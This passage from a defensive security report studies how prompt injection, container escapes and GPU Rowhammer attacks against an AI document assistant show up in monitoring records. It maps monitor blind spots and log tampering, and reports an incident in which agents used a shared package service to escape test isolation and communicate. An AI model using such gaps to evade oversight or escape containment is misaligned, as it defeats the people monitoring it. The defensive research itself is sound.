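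The law firm could also record activity in its own containers by running a tracing program inside each one, as King and colleagues did. The only help it would need from the cloud company is one extra permission. However, malicious code in the container could try to interfere with the tracing program. The attempt would appear in the trace, but the researchers' detectors don't check for it.

### Why Falco can't recognise the instruction

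Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, compares system calls with a list of rules. It can raise an alarm when a shell starts in a container or when a program reads a password file. Falco can report which program opened which file, but not why. The agent received the hidden sentence in the contract as part of an ordinary network transfer, which involves the same system calls as receiving any other text.

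Rules like this work well for containers that do the same few things every day. A gateway forwards requests, so it has little reason to start a shell. Microsoft treats a shell started by the gateway as the most valuable early clue in the LiteLLM break-in. Other clues were programs reading the gateway's environment variables, Python code opening its database, and connections to unfamiliar servers. Any one of these could come from an administrator doing maintenance, so Microsoft advises defenders to look for several together.

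Recording which process started which also helps. In the Kestra break-in, the attackers renamed the miner, so a rule that looks for a miner's name would miss it. But the renamed program still descended from software that had no reason to start it.

An agent's container is much harder to judge, because starting shells, writing scripts and contacting servers are part of the agent's job. King and colleagues found that typical harmless and malicious sessions looked alike on the system-call measurements that mattered most, and that only the most extreme tenth or so of sessions differed. Falco's default rules scored between 0.56 and 0.58, little better than guessing. Those rules suit servers, and an operator who wrote rules for a particular agent could probably do better. For example, the law firm could raise an alarm whenever the invoice tool contacts an address outside the firm.

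Normal behavior also varies between agents. One of King's detectors did much worse on a second agent, mainly because it relied on a count of temporary files. The first agent created some in every session, while the second created none in 57% of its sessions.

### What system-call records miss

Some attacks never start a new program. In the RAGFlow break-in, malicious code ran inside the application's own process. Several days earlier, the attackers had used the application's normal web request code to make it fetch an address they chose. That request was a useful early warning, but it could easily look normal because an application that answers questions from documents has good reasons to fetch web pages. Malicious code in a pickle file would also be hard to spot in an inference server. The server already holds the model and the prompts, so the code wouldn't need to open anything unusual.

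A monitor can also lose track of an attack that pauses. Suppose the supplier's program writes a script to a shared folder and exits, and a nightly backup job runs the script hours later. The script is the only connection between the backup job and the agent. Agent-Warden tracks such connections by marking the agent's processes, any file that a marked process writes, and any process that reads a marked file. In a test by Cui and colleagues, it reconstructed a chain of this kind that was missing from the agent's own log.

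But the marks spread quickly. If the agent saves a total that the accounts program reads, Agent-Warden marks that program and every file it writes afterwards. A mark shows only that the agent might have influenced something, so an investigator still has to find out whether it did. Agent-Warden also follows only processes and ordinary files, so it can't track data that moves over a network connection or through GPU memory.

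Stronger isolation also removes some of what an operator can observe from the host. If the agent runs under gVisor, an eBPF program on the host records mainly gVisor's own activity. If the agent runs in a small virtual machine, the operator needs a monitor inside it. The added isolation is usually worth the lost visibility, but an operator who adds it without changing the monitoring will end up with fewer records.

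All of these tools depend on an uncompromised operating-system kernel, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. After a successful escape, an attacker with root can switch off the monitor or alter its records. The escape may therefore be the last event that the host reports reliably, and that report survives only if the host has already sent a copy to another machine.

### Image fingerprints and audit logs

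An operator can compare the hash of each running image with a list of approved hashes. A mismatch is strong evidence that someone has replaced an image, although an engineer who updates one in a hurry would also cause a mismatch. A match is weaker evidence that nothing has been tampered with. Copy Fail changes only the copy of a file in memory, and the RAGFlow attackers changed files in a container that was already running, which doesn't change the image's hash. The cloud company also has no list of approved hashes for the drug company's images, because the drug company can upload a new image at any time.

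The orchestrator can keep an audit log of the requests it receives, such as those to start a container or read a stored password. A sudden request from the agent's container for every password in the cluster would be a strong sign of an attack, though the same request from the firm's deployment software might be routine.

The audit log doesn't cover what happens inside a container after it starts. If the drug company exploited NVIDIAScape, the log would contain an ordinary request from a paying customer to start a container. A request sent straight to Docker's socket, like the ones in the Kestra break-in, doesn't go through the orchestrator, so it would be missing from the orchestrator's log.

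### Memory errors as an alarm

On the compute layer, the GPU's count of corrected memory errors is the closest thing to a Rowhammer alarm, and any user of the machine can read it. Most of the flips an attacker causes while searching for useful ones are single flips, so the search should raise the count sharply.

On the RTX A6000, Lin and colleagues found about 14,300 bit flips per memory bank with ECC off, and searching one bank with ECC on took about a day. If most of those bits also flip with ECC on, the count of corrected errors would rise by roughly 600 an hour during the search. A healthy card corrects very few errors, so an administrator who checked the count every hour would have a good chance of noticing.

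The counter has several weaknesses as an alarm:

- With ECC off, there is nothing to count.
- The counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising, so an operator who checks it once a week might misjudge what happened.
- A failing memory chip also causes corrected errors, and the card doesn't log which bits it repaired.
- A triple flip goes into the count as one more successful repair.

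The counter may be even less useful for newer memory, such as HBM3 and GDDR7, because these chips correct some errors internally, leaving fewer visible from outside.

Uncorrectable errors are harder to overlook. The driver writes the location of each one to the system log, every program on the GPU stops, and the card replaces the damaged row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spare rows. A ninth uncorrectable error in the same bank sets a flag that marks the card as defective, and GPUThor reached that point on the A6000 within 18 hours. This would look like a broken card to a support team, and NVIDIA's returns policy would let the owner exchange it.

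The warning also comes too late to stop the attack. With the IOMMU off, an attacker can get root access in the roughly 10 milliseconds before the GPU stops, but reading the error counter takes about 178 milliseconds. The attacker's GPU program then ends along with all the others, but the root access remains. An operator who finds an uncorrectable error on a shared card therefore has some reason to check the host as well as the card.

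A patient attacker can avoid uncorrectable errors while searching for weak bits. Lin and colleagues tested the bits of a row one at a time, so that no two weak bits flipped together until the researchers were ready. This should leave no uncorrectable errors or replaced rows in the records, although corrected errors would still build up.

### Reading GPU memory without a system call

Most programs need a system call to open a file or contact another machine, which gives eBPF an event to record. A program also uses system calls to open the GPU, reserve memory and prepare its work. But once a GPU program is running, the GPU reads data from its memory without going through the host's operating-system kernel, so eBPF has no system call to record for those reads.

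A read through an altered page table entry is no different from a permitted one, so an eBPF program on the host has no event to record. No one seems to have tested this with a monitor running, but GPUThor supports it indirectly. During the 10 milliseconds after an uncorrectable error, the host can't send the GPU new requests, but a GPU program already running can still read memory outside its own process.

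The steps before and after the theft do leave traces. The attacker must reserve a lot of GPU memory to get page tables into the right places, and later send the stolen data over the network. Both steps involve system calls, but so does the normal work of a drug company that runs simulations, which reserves large amounts of memory and uploads large results every day.

Mistakes inside the inference server are just as hard to see from outside. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking GPU memory allocation logs for steady growth in memory use. That could reveal some faults, but a server that reserved all its GPU memory at the start could give one lawyer's memory block to another lawyer without changing the driver's figures. Only the server's own record of its blocks would show the mix-up.

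Another of their suggestions doesn't require seeing the memory. The operator puts a unique, made-up phrase in one customer's context and searches other customers' answers for it. If the phrase turns up, something has leaked. If it doesn't, the operator learns little, because a leak might have involved different text or an answer that didn't repeat the phrase.

### What GPU usage figures reveal

NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool lists the processes on each GPU, the memory they hold, and how busy the GPU is, normally measured as the share of a short interval in which at least one GPU program was running. These figures work well for spotting a cryptocurrency miner on a GPU that should be idle, since mining is only profitable if it continues for a long time. A long training job looks much the same, so the operator has to know what each customer is supposed to be running.

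The miners Microsoft describes ran on the CPU, so they wouldn't appear in GPU figures. An unusually busy CPU is therefore the sign to look for on a gateway.

A theft from GPU memory can be much shorter. Even on an idle GPU, the 90 seconds or so that the GPUBreach team needed to read the memory would raise the day's average usage by only

$$\frac{90}{24 \times 60 \times 60} \approx 0.1\%.$$

On a GPU that is already busy with customers' requests, the figure might not change. The search for useful bit flips takes far longer, but a tenant who rents a GPU by the hour has good reason to keep it busy anyway.

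The process list would be more useful against the supplier than against the drug company. The cloud company expects the drug company to run GPU processes, but a GPU process from an agent that normally adds up invoices would be very suspicious.

### The document-assistant chain, step by step

The table follows the supplier from his contract to the GPU's memory and rates how each step would appear in each layer's records. "Visible" means a defender could tell the step from normal work, and "ambiguous" means innocent work often leaves the same record. The ratings are judgements and assume that the operator keeps all the records described above. The GPU steps also assume a container with access to a vulnerable, shared card, which the law firm's agent doesn't have.

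| Step | Model and tool layer | Container layer | Compute layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract's hidden text enters the prompt | Ambiguous: the text is in the log but may read like the rest of the contract | Invisible | Invisible |
| The agent opens another client's file | Ambiguous: the lawyer may open that file too | Invisible: the agent contacts the document store as usual | Invisible |
| A web address in the answer carries the file's contents out | Visible, if someone checks the addresses in answers | Invisible: the lawyer's browser makes the request | Invisible |
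| The agent runs the supplier's program | Ambiguous: running programs is one of its tools | Ambiguous: new processes are normal here | Invisible |
| The program contacts the supplier's server | Invisible | Visible if the container never needs the internet, otherwise ambiguous | Invisible |
| The program escapes to the host | Invisible | Ambiguous: there may be unusual system calls | Ambiguous: new activity as root, which the attacker may then erase |
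| A GPU program searches for bit flips | Invisible | Ambiguous: one long-running program | Ambiguous with ECC on, because a failing card looks similar; invisible with ECC off |
| A double flip changes a page table with ECC on | Invisible | Ambiguous: GPU programs crash, as they do when a card fails | Ambiguous: the driver logs an error, but too late to stop the attack |
| The GPU program reads other tenants' memory | Invisible | Invisible: no system call | Invisible: the reads look normal |
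| The stolen data leaves the machine | Invisible | Visible if the container never needs the internet, otherwise ambiguous | Invisible |

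## Does combining signals from several layers help?

Most steps of the supplier's attack look ambiguous in any one layer's records, but combining records from two layers can make them clearer. Suppose the tool log shows that the agent ran a program to add up invoices, and the system calls show that this program opened a file of access keys. An operator might ignore either event alone, because agents often run programs and some programs need keys. Together they are suspicious, because adding up invoices doesn't require a key.

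King and colleagues tested this idea in September 2026 by also giving their ten detectors both kinds of record at once.

### How the researchers made the sessions

The agent in all 4,047 sessions was Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. About half the sessions used tools from 31 real MCP servers, some of which the researchers had altered to behave maliciously. In the other half, any attack came through a file, a web page, a document search, the agent's saved memory or the user's request.

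A planted attack doesn't always happen, because the model may refuse or never use the tampered tool. King and colleagues therefore chose a sign of success for each attack in advance, such as a program opening a credentials file and then sending data. They counted a session as malicious only if that sign appeared in the records, and 1,358 sessions qualified. They treated 2,293 as harmless, including 1,002 in which the agent never triggered the planted attack, and excluded 396 unclear ones.

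This labelling makes the test easier, because every session labelled malicious left a visible trace in at least one record. Some planted attacks, such as one that hides data in the timing of tool calls, leave no trace in either record, and the researchers scored those sessions as harmless. The results therefore measure how well detectors recognise visible traces, but not how many attacks would leave none.

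### Which attacks become easier to detect

The scores below average the ten detectors. As before, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Attack | Better single record | Both records |
|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies a credential into a log file | 0.976 (system calls) | 0.970 |
| Hidden instructions make the agent write something the user didn't ask for | 0.967 (prompts and tool calls) | 0.970 |
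| An attack in several stages leaves something behind for later | 0.883 (prompts and tool calls) | 0.982 |
| The agent or a tool reads a credential directly | 0.882 (system calls) | 0.978 |
| Injected text makes the agent run a command | 0.846 (system calls) | 0.915 |
| A tool's description contains a hidden instruction | 0.783 (prompts and tool calls) | 0.902 |
| An attacker manipulates the agent's preferences | 0.701 (system calls) | 0.834 |

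Combining records from several layers scored highest on 11 of the 12 kinds of attack in the study. The exception was the secret copying of credentials, where the difference was too small to matter. Combining records helps most when each contains part of the evidence, and little when one of them already reveals the attack.

The supplier's attempt to run code resembles the row about running a command. On average, detectors with both records ranked a malicious session below a harmless one about one time in twelve, compared with one in six without both.

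### Attacks the detectors haven't seen before

Those detectors had trained on examples of the same attacks. King and colleagues also sorted the attacks into seven families, withheld one family at a time from training, and tested the detectors on that family. This test is closer to what an operator faces when someone invents a new attack.

| Detector | Prompts and tool calls | System calls | Both |
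|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN, a model pretrained on tables of numbers | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B, a general language model shown 14 labelled examples | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model trained on the sessions | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model trained on the sessions | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

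New attacks are clearly harder. With both records, XGBoost scored 0.988 on familiar attacks and 0.850 on unfamiliar ones.

All ten detectors did better with both records than with only the prompts and tool calls, by more than chance would explain. Compared with using system calls alone, the combination was clearly better for four detectors and clearly worse for Llama-3.1-8B. The results for the other five were inconclusive. The researchers think Llama learned details of the training prompts that didn't carry over to new attacks.

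So an operator who already logs prompts and tool calls has good reason to log system calls too. Adding prompts to a good system-call detector may help little, and could make it worse.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

An operator can't tell from a score between 0.5 and 1 how many alarms to expect. That also depends on the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. King and colleagues report the results of setting a threshold on 1,871 sessions, 731 of them malicious, that used tools from MCP servers.

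| Detector | What it read | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Attacks caught when it may flag at most 1% of harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Both records | 92.2% | 3.8% | 86.2% |
| TabPFN | Both records | 91.7% | 4.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-80B | Both records | 73.2% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | System calls | 98.1% | 2.6% | 82.2% |
| Cisco's scanner for MCP tools | Tool descriptions | 15.9% | 16.3% | No adjustable threshold |

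These figures cover only one kind of record per detector, so they don't show how many false alarms the combination prevents. The detectors had also trained on the same kinds of attack, and the researchers chose the 1% thresholds using the test sessions. Qwen's result drops sharply in the last column because it gave many sessions exactly the same confidence, so no threshold can separate them.

Cisco's scanner looks for known suspicious phrases before the agent runs. It was unlikely to catch many of the attacks here, because 52 of the 82 malicious tool designs changed only the tool's code, not its description. Its reported false-alarm rate may be somewhat too high, though, because some of the "harmless" sessions include a tampered tool that the agent never used, and a warning about such a tool would be correct.

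Falco's default rules flagged every session in the study, harmless or not.

### Ten attacks in 100,000 sessions

More than a third of the sessions in that test were malicious. A real service would see a far smaller proportion of attacks, so at the same detection and false-alarm rates, a larger share of its alerts would be false.

Suppose a service handles 100,000 sessions a day and ten are malicious. A prompt detector catches 90% of attacks, a system-call detector catches 80%, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. The prompt detector alone gives 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

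The operator could instead raise an alarm only when both detectors flag a session. If they miss attacks independently, they will both catch $10 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 7.2$ attacks a day. The number of false alarms is

$$99{,}990 \times 0.01 \times q,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the system-call detector also flags a harmless session that the prompt detector has flagged. If their errors are independent, $q$ is 0.01 and there are about 10 false alarms. If the system-call detector repeats half of the prompt detector's mistakes, $q$ is 0.5 and there are about 500.

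| When to raise an alarm | True alarms | False alarms with independent errors | False alarms with half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt detector flags the session | 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both detectors flag it | 7.2 | 10 | 500 |
| Either detector flags it | 9.8 | 1,990 | 1,500 |

Checking the prompt detector's alarms would take about 168 hours of work a day at ten minutes per alarm. Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm would cut this to under 3 hours if their errors are independent, but only to about 85 hours if they share half of their errors.

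The detectors probably share some errors. If a lawyer asks the assistant for something it has never done before, such as converting an old archive, both the tool calls and the system calls will look unusual. An operator should therefore measure the overlap on ordinary sessions before relying on the lower figure. Overlap matters much less for the attacks, because the number caught by both detectors will average between 7 and 8 of the ten, whichever attacks each one misses.

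Combining verdicts only helps if both detectors are good. In King and colleagues' comparison with Cisco's scanner, XGBoost caught 674 of the 731 attacks. Accepting an alarm from either tool would have raised this to 682 but added the scanner's false alarms, while requiring both to raise an alarm would have cut it to 108.

XGBoost did better by using both kinds of evidence before classifying each session. Its input was 86 numbers per session, 57 from the system calls and 29 from the prompts, tool descriptions and tool calls. It could therefore learn, for example, that starting many programs is more suspicious when the agent has made few tool calls.

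### How a monitor links a tool call to its effects

Session totals may be enough to raise an alarm, but an investigator also needs to know which tool call led to which system call. King and colleagues solved only the easier part of this problem, assigning each system call to a session. They gave each container its own tracing program. In a test of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in the wrong session's log.

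Within a session, AgentSight uses three kinds of clue. Suppose the law firm's model outputs a tool call to open invoices.csv, and a moment later a Python program opens a file with that name.

- Process ancestry: Linux records which process started each new one, so AgentSight can trace the Python program back to the agent.
- Timing: AgentSight looks for system activity within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's response.
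- Matching content: the file name in the tool call is the same as the one in the system call. Web addresses and commands can match in the same way.

Each clue can fail. Ancestry doesn't help if an unrelated program uses a file the agent left behind. Timing can mislead when one agent serves two lawyers at once, and it misses a program that waits a minute before acting. Content matching fails if the supplier's program downloads a second program, because the model's response never contained the names of the files the second program opens.

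Agent-Warden covers files left behind, because its marks follow files as well as programs. It attaches each file's mark to the operating-system kernel's record of the file rather than to the file's name, so renaming the file doesn't remove the mark.

When a program finishes, it also passes its mark to the program that started it, so that a short-lived helper doesn't break the connection. This can go wrong if that parent has already exited, because Linux then assigns the helper a new parent, which may be the process that manages the whole system. Under Agent-Warden's rules, that process would then receive the mark and pass it to every program it starts afterwards.

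### How well the joining methods have been tested

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on one prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to another server, as if this were part of building the program. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, from which a second language model correctly flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task.

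This shows that the method can work, but one attack is not enough to estimate a detection rate, and Zheng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. The second model also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker could try to inject instructions into it too. The other two case studies were about debugging an agent that kept repeating a failed search and six agents that interfered with one another.

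Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden more often, but on a single scenario. A script started by the agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an independent program on the host later read it. In one recorded run, that read came tens of seconds after the agent had finished. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the tool on two types of processor, so it works reliably in the situation it was built for. It isn't designed to determine whether a chain is an attack, and the marks can disappear if the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

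The two tools would complement each other, because AgentSight reads the prompts and Agent-Warden can follow a file to an unrelated program. Neither paper tests them together.

### The same diagnosis for different agents

Agents also record their actions in different ways, which makes it hard to investigate them all with one tool. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates the logs of five agent systems into a common format with 13 event types. Its program then determines what started an action, whether the action succeeded, and whether a policy written beforehand allowed it.

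It joins events more strictly than AgentSight does. It links a tool call to its result only if both have the same identifier, and it doesn't treat timing or similar wording as proof that one event caused another. This matters when an agent does several things at once. If a file write succeeds and a separate command then fails, a program that relies on timing alone might report that the write failed.

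The identifier also distinguishes requests from completed actions. If a model requests another client's file and the document store denies access, the request alone would look like theft, but the matching result shows that the agent never received the file.

Three of the agent systems supply their own identifiers, and Ying and colleagues had to create them for the other two. TaskWeaver, one of those two, had the worst results, with 19 of 24 cases fully correct, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

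AgentTriage got every required part of the diagnosis right, including the supporting evidence, in 103 of 120 cases (85.8%). The best alternative, a language model that read the same records, did so in 68.3%. Two people had labelled each case without seeing the program's answers, and a third settled the 17.5% of cases on which they disagreed.

AgentTriage took about 6 to 12 milliseconds per diagnosis because it uses fixed rules and no language model. When a required record is missing, it is supposed to report that it can't make a diagnosis. It uses only the agents' own records, so it provides evidence for joining events by identifier but doesn't show that adding system calls would help.

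### Cost and privacy

The monitoring tools slow an agent only slightly, but AgentSight's figures leave out the price of running its second language model.

Storage could cost more. At King and colleagues' average of 3,500 events per session, 100,000 sessions a day would produce 350 million events. An operator may not need all of them to detect attacks. A small language model that read a short summary of each session's system calls scored 0.836 on unfamiliar attacks, while four detectors that read the full event sequences scored between 0.52 and 0.58. The operator could keep the summaries long term and delete the full records after a few weeks, but investigators would then have less evidence about attacks discovered later.

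Privacy is a harder objection, because combining records normally means storing prompts, and the law firm's prompts contain clients' documents. The firm could run a system-call detector continuously and let an investigator open the prompts only after an alarm. Llama's score of 0.922 on system calls alone suggests this could work fairly well. The firm would still miss many attacks that change only the agent's words.

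Raw system calls can also contain private data. King and colleagues' tracing program recorded up to 256 bytes of the text in each call, enough to include an access key or the opening lines of a contract. Their summaries contained mostly counts, but also network addresses and the names of temporary files.

### Attackers who tamper with the records

An attacker who knows about the monitoring may try to change the logs. Keeping two records helps if the attacker can alter only one, because the two then won't match. In King and colleagues' sessions, attacks that poisoned an audit log scored 0.608 with prompts and tool calls alone but 0.932 with system calls, though this result is based on only 11 malicious sessions.

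Two records help much less if one break-in gives the attacker control of both. The law firm's gateway runs on the same host as the agent, so someone with root access there could alter both the gateway's log and the system-call records, unless the firm had already copied them to another machine. Ying and colleagues' checks can find a damaged or incomplete record, but they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

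### Attacks written for a test

Researchers staged all the attacks in these studies, and detectors may learn to recognize details of the staging. King and colleagues, for example, used fake credentials and sent stolen data to addresses reserved for documentation, which a real thief wouldn't use. To test how much such details mattered, they hid most network addresses and temporary file names and retrained Llama. Its score on unfamiliar attacks fell from 0.922 to 0.759. Real attacks also leave useful clues in addresses and file names, so the lower score may understate how well the detector would work in practice, but the higher one probably overstates it.

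Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to other agents. King and colleagues tried four of their detectors on 592 sessions that used a different model and agent program. Three still scored above 0.84, but TabPFN fell to 0.662. The attacks in these sessions came from families already in the detectors' training data.

None of the attackers in King and colleagues' sessions tried to evade the detectors. A real attacker could split the work across several sessions, or make the malicious program behave more like the programs the agent normally runs. Filters for injected text did much worse against attacks designed to get past them, and there is little reason to expect system-call detectors to be immune.

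### Signals from the GPU

None of these four studies uses signals from a GPU. King and colleagues recorded 15 kinds of system call, covering programs, files and network connections. Because Linux presents the GPU as a file, these records would show a program opening it, but not the requests the program then sends to the driver.

Some combinations seem worth testing. A GPU process in the agent's container would be easier to judge if the tool log showed only a request to add up invoices. A sudden rise in corrected memory errors would be more worrying if it began soon after a new customer's program started.

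The memory errors would be hard to link to other signals. The counter covers the whole card and doesn't record which program caused an error, so neither process ancestry nor a shared identifier would help. Only timing remains, and it can't separate the law firm's activity from the drug company's while both are using the card.

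## Where can a chain be broken?

The supplier's attack fails if any one step fails, so the law firm doesn't need a perfect defence at every layer. All four of his routes begin when the model follows an instruction in his contract. After that, he needs a way to send data out, code running next to the model, an unpatched host, or a GPU shared with someone else. Controls at the boundaries between the layers can remove these.

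### Giving the agent less to misuse

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. When a lawyer asks an AI agent about a catering contract, the agent needs that contract and perhaps the caterer's invoices. It doesn't need her clients' files, and if it can't access them, an attacker can steal much less through a hidden instruction.

The firm could also remove the agent's tool for running programs, since all three routes to the lower layers require the agent to run code the attacker chose. The firm mostly uses this tool to add up invoices, which a fixed function could do instead. The model could still give that function the wrong numbers, but nobody could use it to start a GPU program. The lawyers would no longer be able to run calculations the developers hadn't anticipated.

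Permissions are harder to set for an agent than for ordinary software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions once. An agent's task changes with every request, so somebody has to write a new policy each time.

One option is to have the model write the policy, as in Progent, a system that also updates the policy after each tool call. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested Progent with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. The policies let through 676 of 13,935 attacks. They also interfered with legitimate work. When there was no attack, the agents completed 43.8% of their tasks with Progent and 59.4% without it.

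*Bounded Agents* (2026) found a similar drawback to limiting the authority that agents delegate. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of completed tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points in a strict mode and 8.6 in an interactive mode.

### Tracking which data may influence which action

Permissions determine whether an agent can open a file, while information-flow control also governs what happens to the contents afterwards. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposed CaMeL, the best-known version for agents.

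Suppose the assistant can also send email, and a lawyer asks it to find the notice period in the catering contract and send it to her colleague Anna. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would handle the request in these steps:

1. A privileged model reads the lawyer's request, but not the contract, and writes a short program that fetches the contract, extracts the notice period and emails it to Anna.
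2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the contract and returns the notice period. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against written rules.

The caterer's grey line about the lunch menu reaches only the quarantined model. It might make that model return the wrong notice period, but it can't add a step to the program.

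The tags are needed because a correct plan can still use a bad value. If the lawyer asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the attacker can put his own account number on it. The assistant then follows the plan she wanted but pays the attacker. A rule could prevent this by requiring account numbers to come from the firm's records.

Other systems, such as FIDES, label everything the planning model has read. A model mixes its inputs together, so a cautious system has to assume that each one influenced the output:

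$$L(\text{output}) = L(x_1) \cup L(x_2) \cup \dots \cup L(x_n),$$

where $L(x)$ is the set of sources behind $x$. Once the agent has read a supplier's contract, a web page and a client's file, its output carries all three labels, and the rules may permit hardly anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured how many tasks an agent can still complete under strict rules. Their system checks the whole plan before it runs anything. With flow control on, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Many legitimate tasks require an action that depends on outside text, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

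### How much security and usefulness the tests found

Xu and colleagues compared five defences on AgentDojo. The figures are averages over their 15 models.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent: the model writes a policy | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard: the model plans the tool calls in advance | 40.1% | 3.1% | 60,500 |
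| DRIFT: the model plans the calls and lists limits on their contents | 35.7% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite: fixed code decides what the model may do | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL would probably do better with a stronger model. Thirteen of the 15 models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and many were bad at writing the programs that CaMeL needs. One of them produced no working program in 68% of runs, compared with about 3% for a better model. Counting only blocked attacks can also miss failed tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that another model, MiniMax-M2.7, usually fetched the data under CaMeL but stopped before finishing the user's task.

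CapLite, the design by Xu and colleagues, requires the model to commit to every action that changes something before it reads any outside text. The recipient, amount or destination must also appear in the user's request. Hidden text can still affect which files the agent reads and what its answer contains, so the supplier could try to get another client's details into a web address in the answer. The law firm would therefore also have to remove unfamiliar web addresses from answers.

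The attacks in the table used fixed wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to improve each injection over six rounds, with the injection's success rate as the only feedback. With GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, the improved attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 7.7% with Progent and 6.4% with DRIFT. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced usefulness by at most 7 points in this test, less than half the reduction in the other one, so an operator should measure the loss on its own model and tasks.

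Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are riskier. Under the fixed attacks, with no defence, GPT-4o-mini followed the attacker's instructions 87.5% of the time when the user had told it to carry out whatever instructions were in a document. The rates for more precise requests were 43.3% and 63.9%. Lawyers can therefore lower the risk just by asking for something specific.

A better trade-off may be possible. The system that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *AGENTARMOR* reconstructs how data moved through the agent's earlier steps and checks each new action against that. They report that attacks succeeded 3% of the time on AgentDojo and usefulness fell by only about 1%. But the developers ran this test themselves, and Ma's team didn't include the system in its adaptive test.

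Flow control also increases model usage. With GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens for the median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 computer-use tasks, with up to five attempts at each, cost $5.40 with CaMeL (about 32 cents a task) and $76.07 with FIDES. For a law firm, CaMeL's cost would matter far less than an assistant leaving half its work undone.

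### Restricting the model or improving it

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that operators should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resist attack, but attackers kept getting past their defenses, and the same has happened with language models. The paper also examines eleven real attacks on products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code and finds that in each one, data flowed somewhere it shouldn't have.

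Written rules also have an advantage over training, because when an operator narrows a list of permitted actions, everything that was forbidden before stays forbidden. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee that it will still refuse everything it refused before.

The case for improving the model is also strong. Attacks on Opus 5 rarely succeeded in Gray Swan's test, and improving the model takes away none of the agent's abilities. Some rules also need judgement. No formal rule can fully define "sensitive" for a law firm, but a good model can often recognise sensitive material. The paper accepts that better models help and that nobody can yet reliably turn a plain English request into a correct policy, but it objects to making the model the only barrier.

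Another objection is that capable agents will break out of whatever contains them. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to reach the internet and to communicate between supposedly separate test runs. The paper attributes this to how OpenAI built the barrier, since the service could make requests on the agents' behalf. That seems right, but a large system has many such services, and the defender has to find all of them.

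A better model follows hidden instructions less often, and restrictions reduce the damage when a model does follow them. The law firm can't do much to improve the small model it hosts itself, so it has to rely more on restrictions.

### Credentials that are hard to steal

The agent's container holds an internal token. If the token expires after ten minutes, it is useless to a thief who wants to sell it a week later. But an automated attack can use it immediately, and the one Sharma and Sedai reconstructed took 86 seconds.

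Keeping the credential out of the container altogether is safer. The gateway already does this with the vendors' keys, and the firm could do the same for its other services. A separate program would attach the credential only to approved requests sent to one destination. Code running in the agent's container could still misuse the service, but it couldn't copy the credential and use it elsewhere.

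### Why an approved destination can still leak data

An operator can also block every outgoing connection that isn't on an approved list. The law firm's agent needs only the document store and the gateway, so the list would be short. The block would stop the supplier's program from contacting his server directly.

But a list of approved destinations doesn't control what the agent sends to them or who reads it there. In Mandiant's test, the assistant sent code to an approved website where the testers had an account. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message.

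Even looking up an address can leak data. To find a website, a computer asks a name server where the site is. If that server doesn't know, the question may reach a server run by the site's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive a secret when the agent looks up a name under that domain with the secret in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such an attack on Claude Code, which required approval for many network commands but had overlooked one that performs these lookups.

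A cap on lookups is good protection for large files such as model weights, but it does almost nothing for access keys, which should be out of the agent's reach anyway. If each lookup carried 100 bytes, one would be enough for a key, but a 16 GB model would take 160 million, or about six months at ten lookups a second.

The firm can close more of these gaps by approving particular accounts and actions as well as websites, and by resolving only the domain names on its list. These limits don't apply to the lawyer's browser, so the firm still has to filter the web addresses in the model's answers.

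### ActPlane and rules in the operating system

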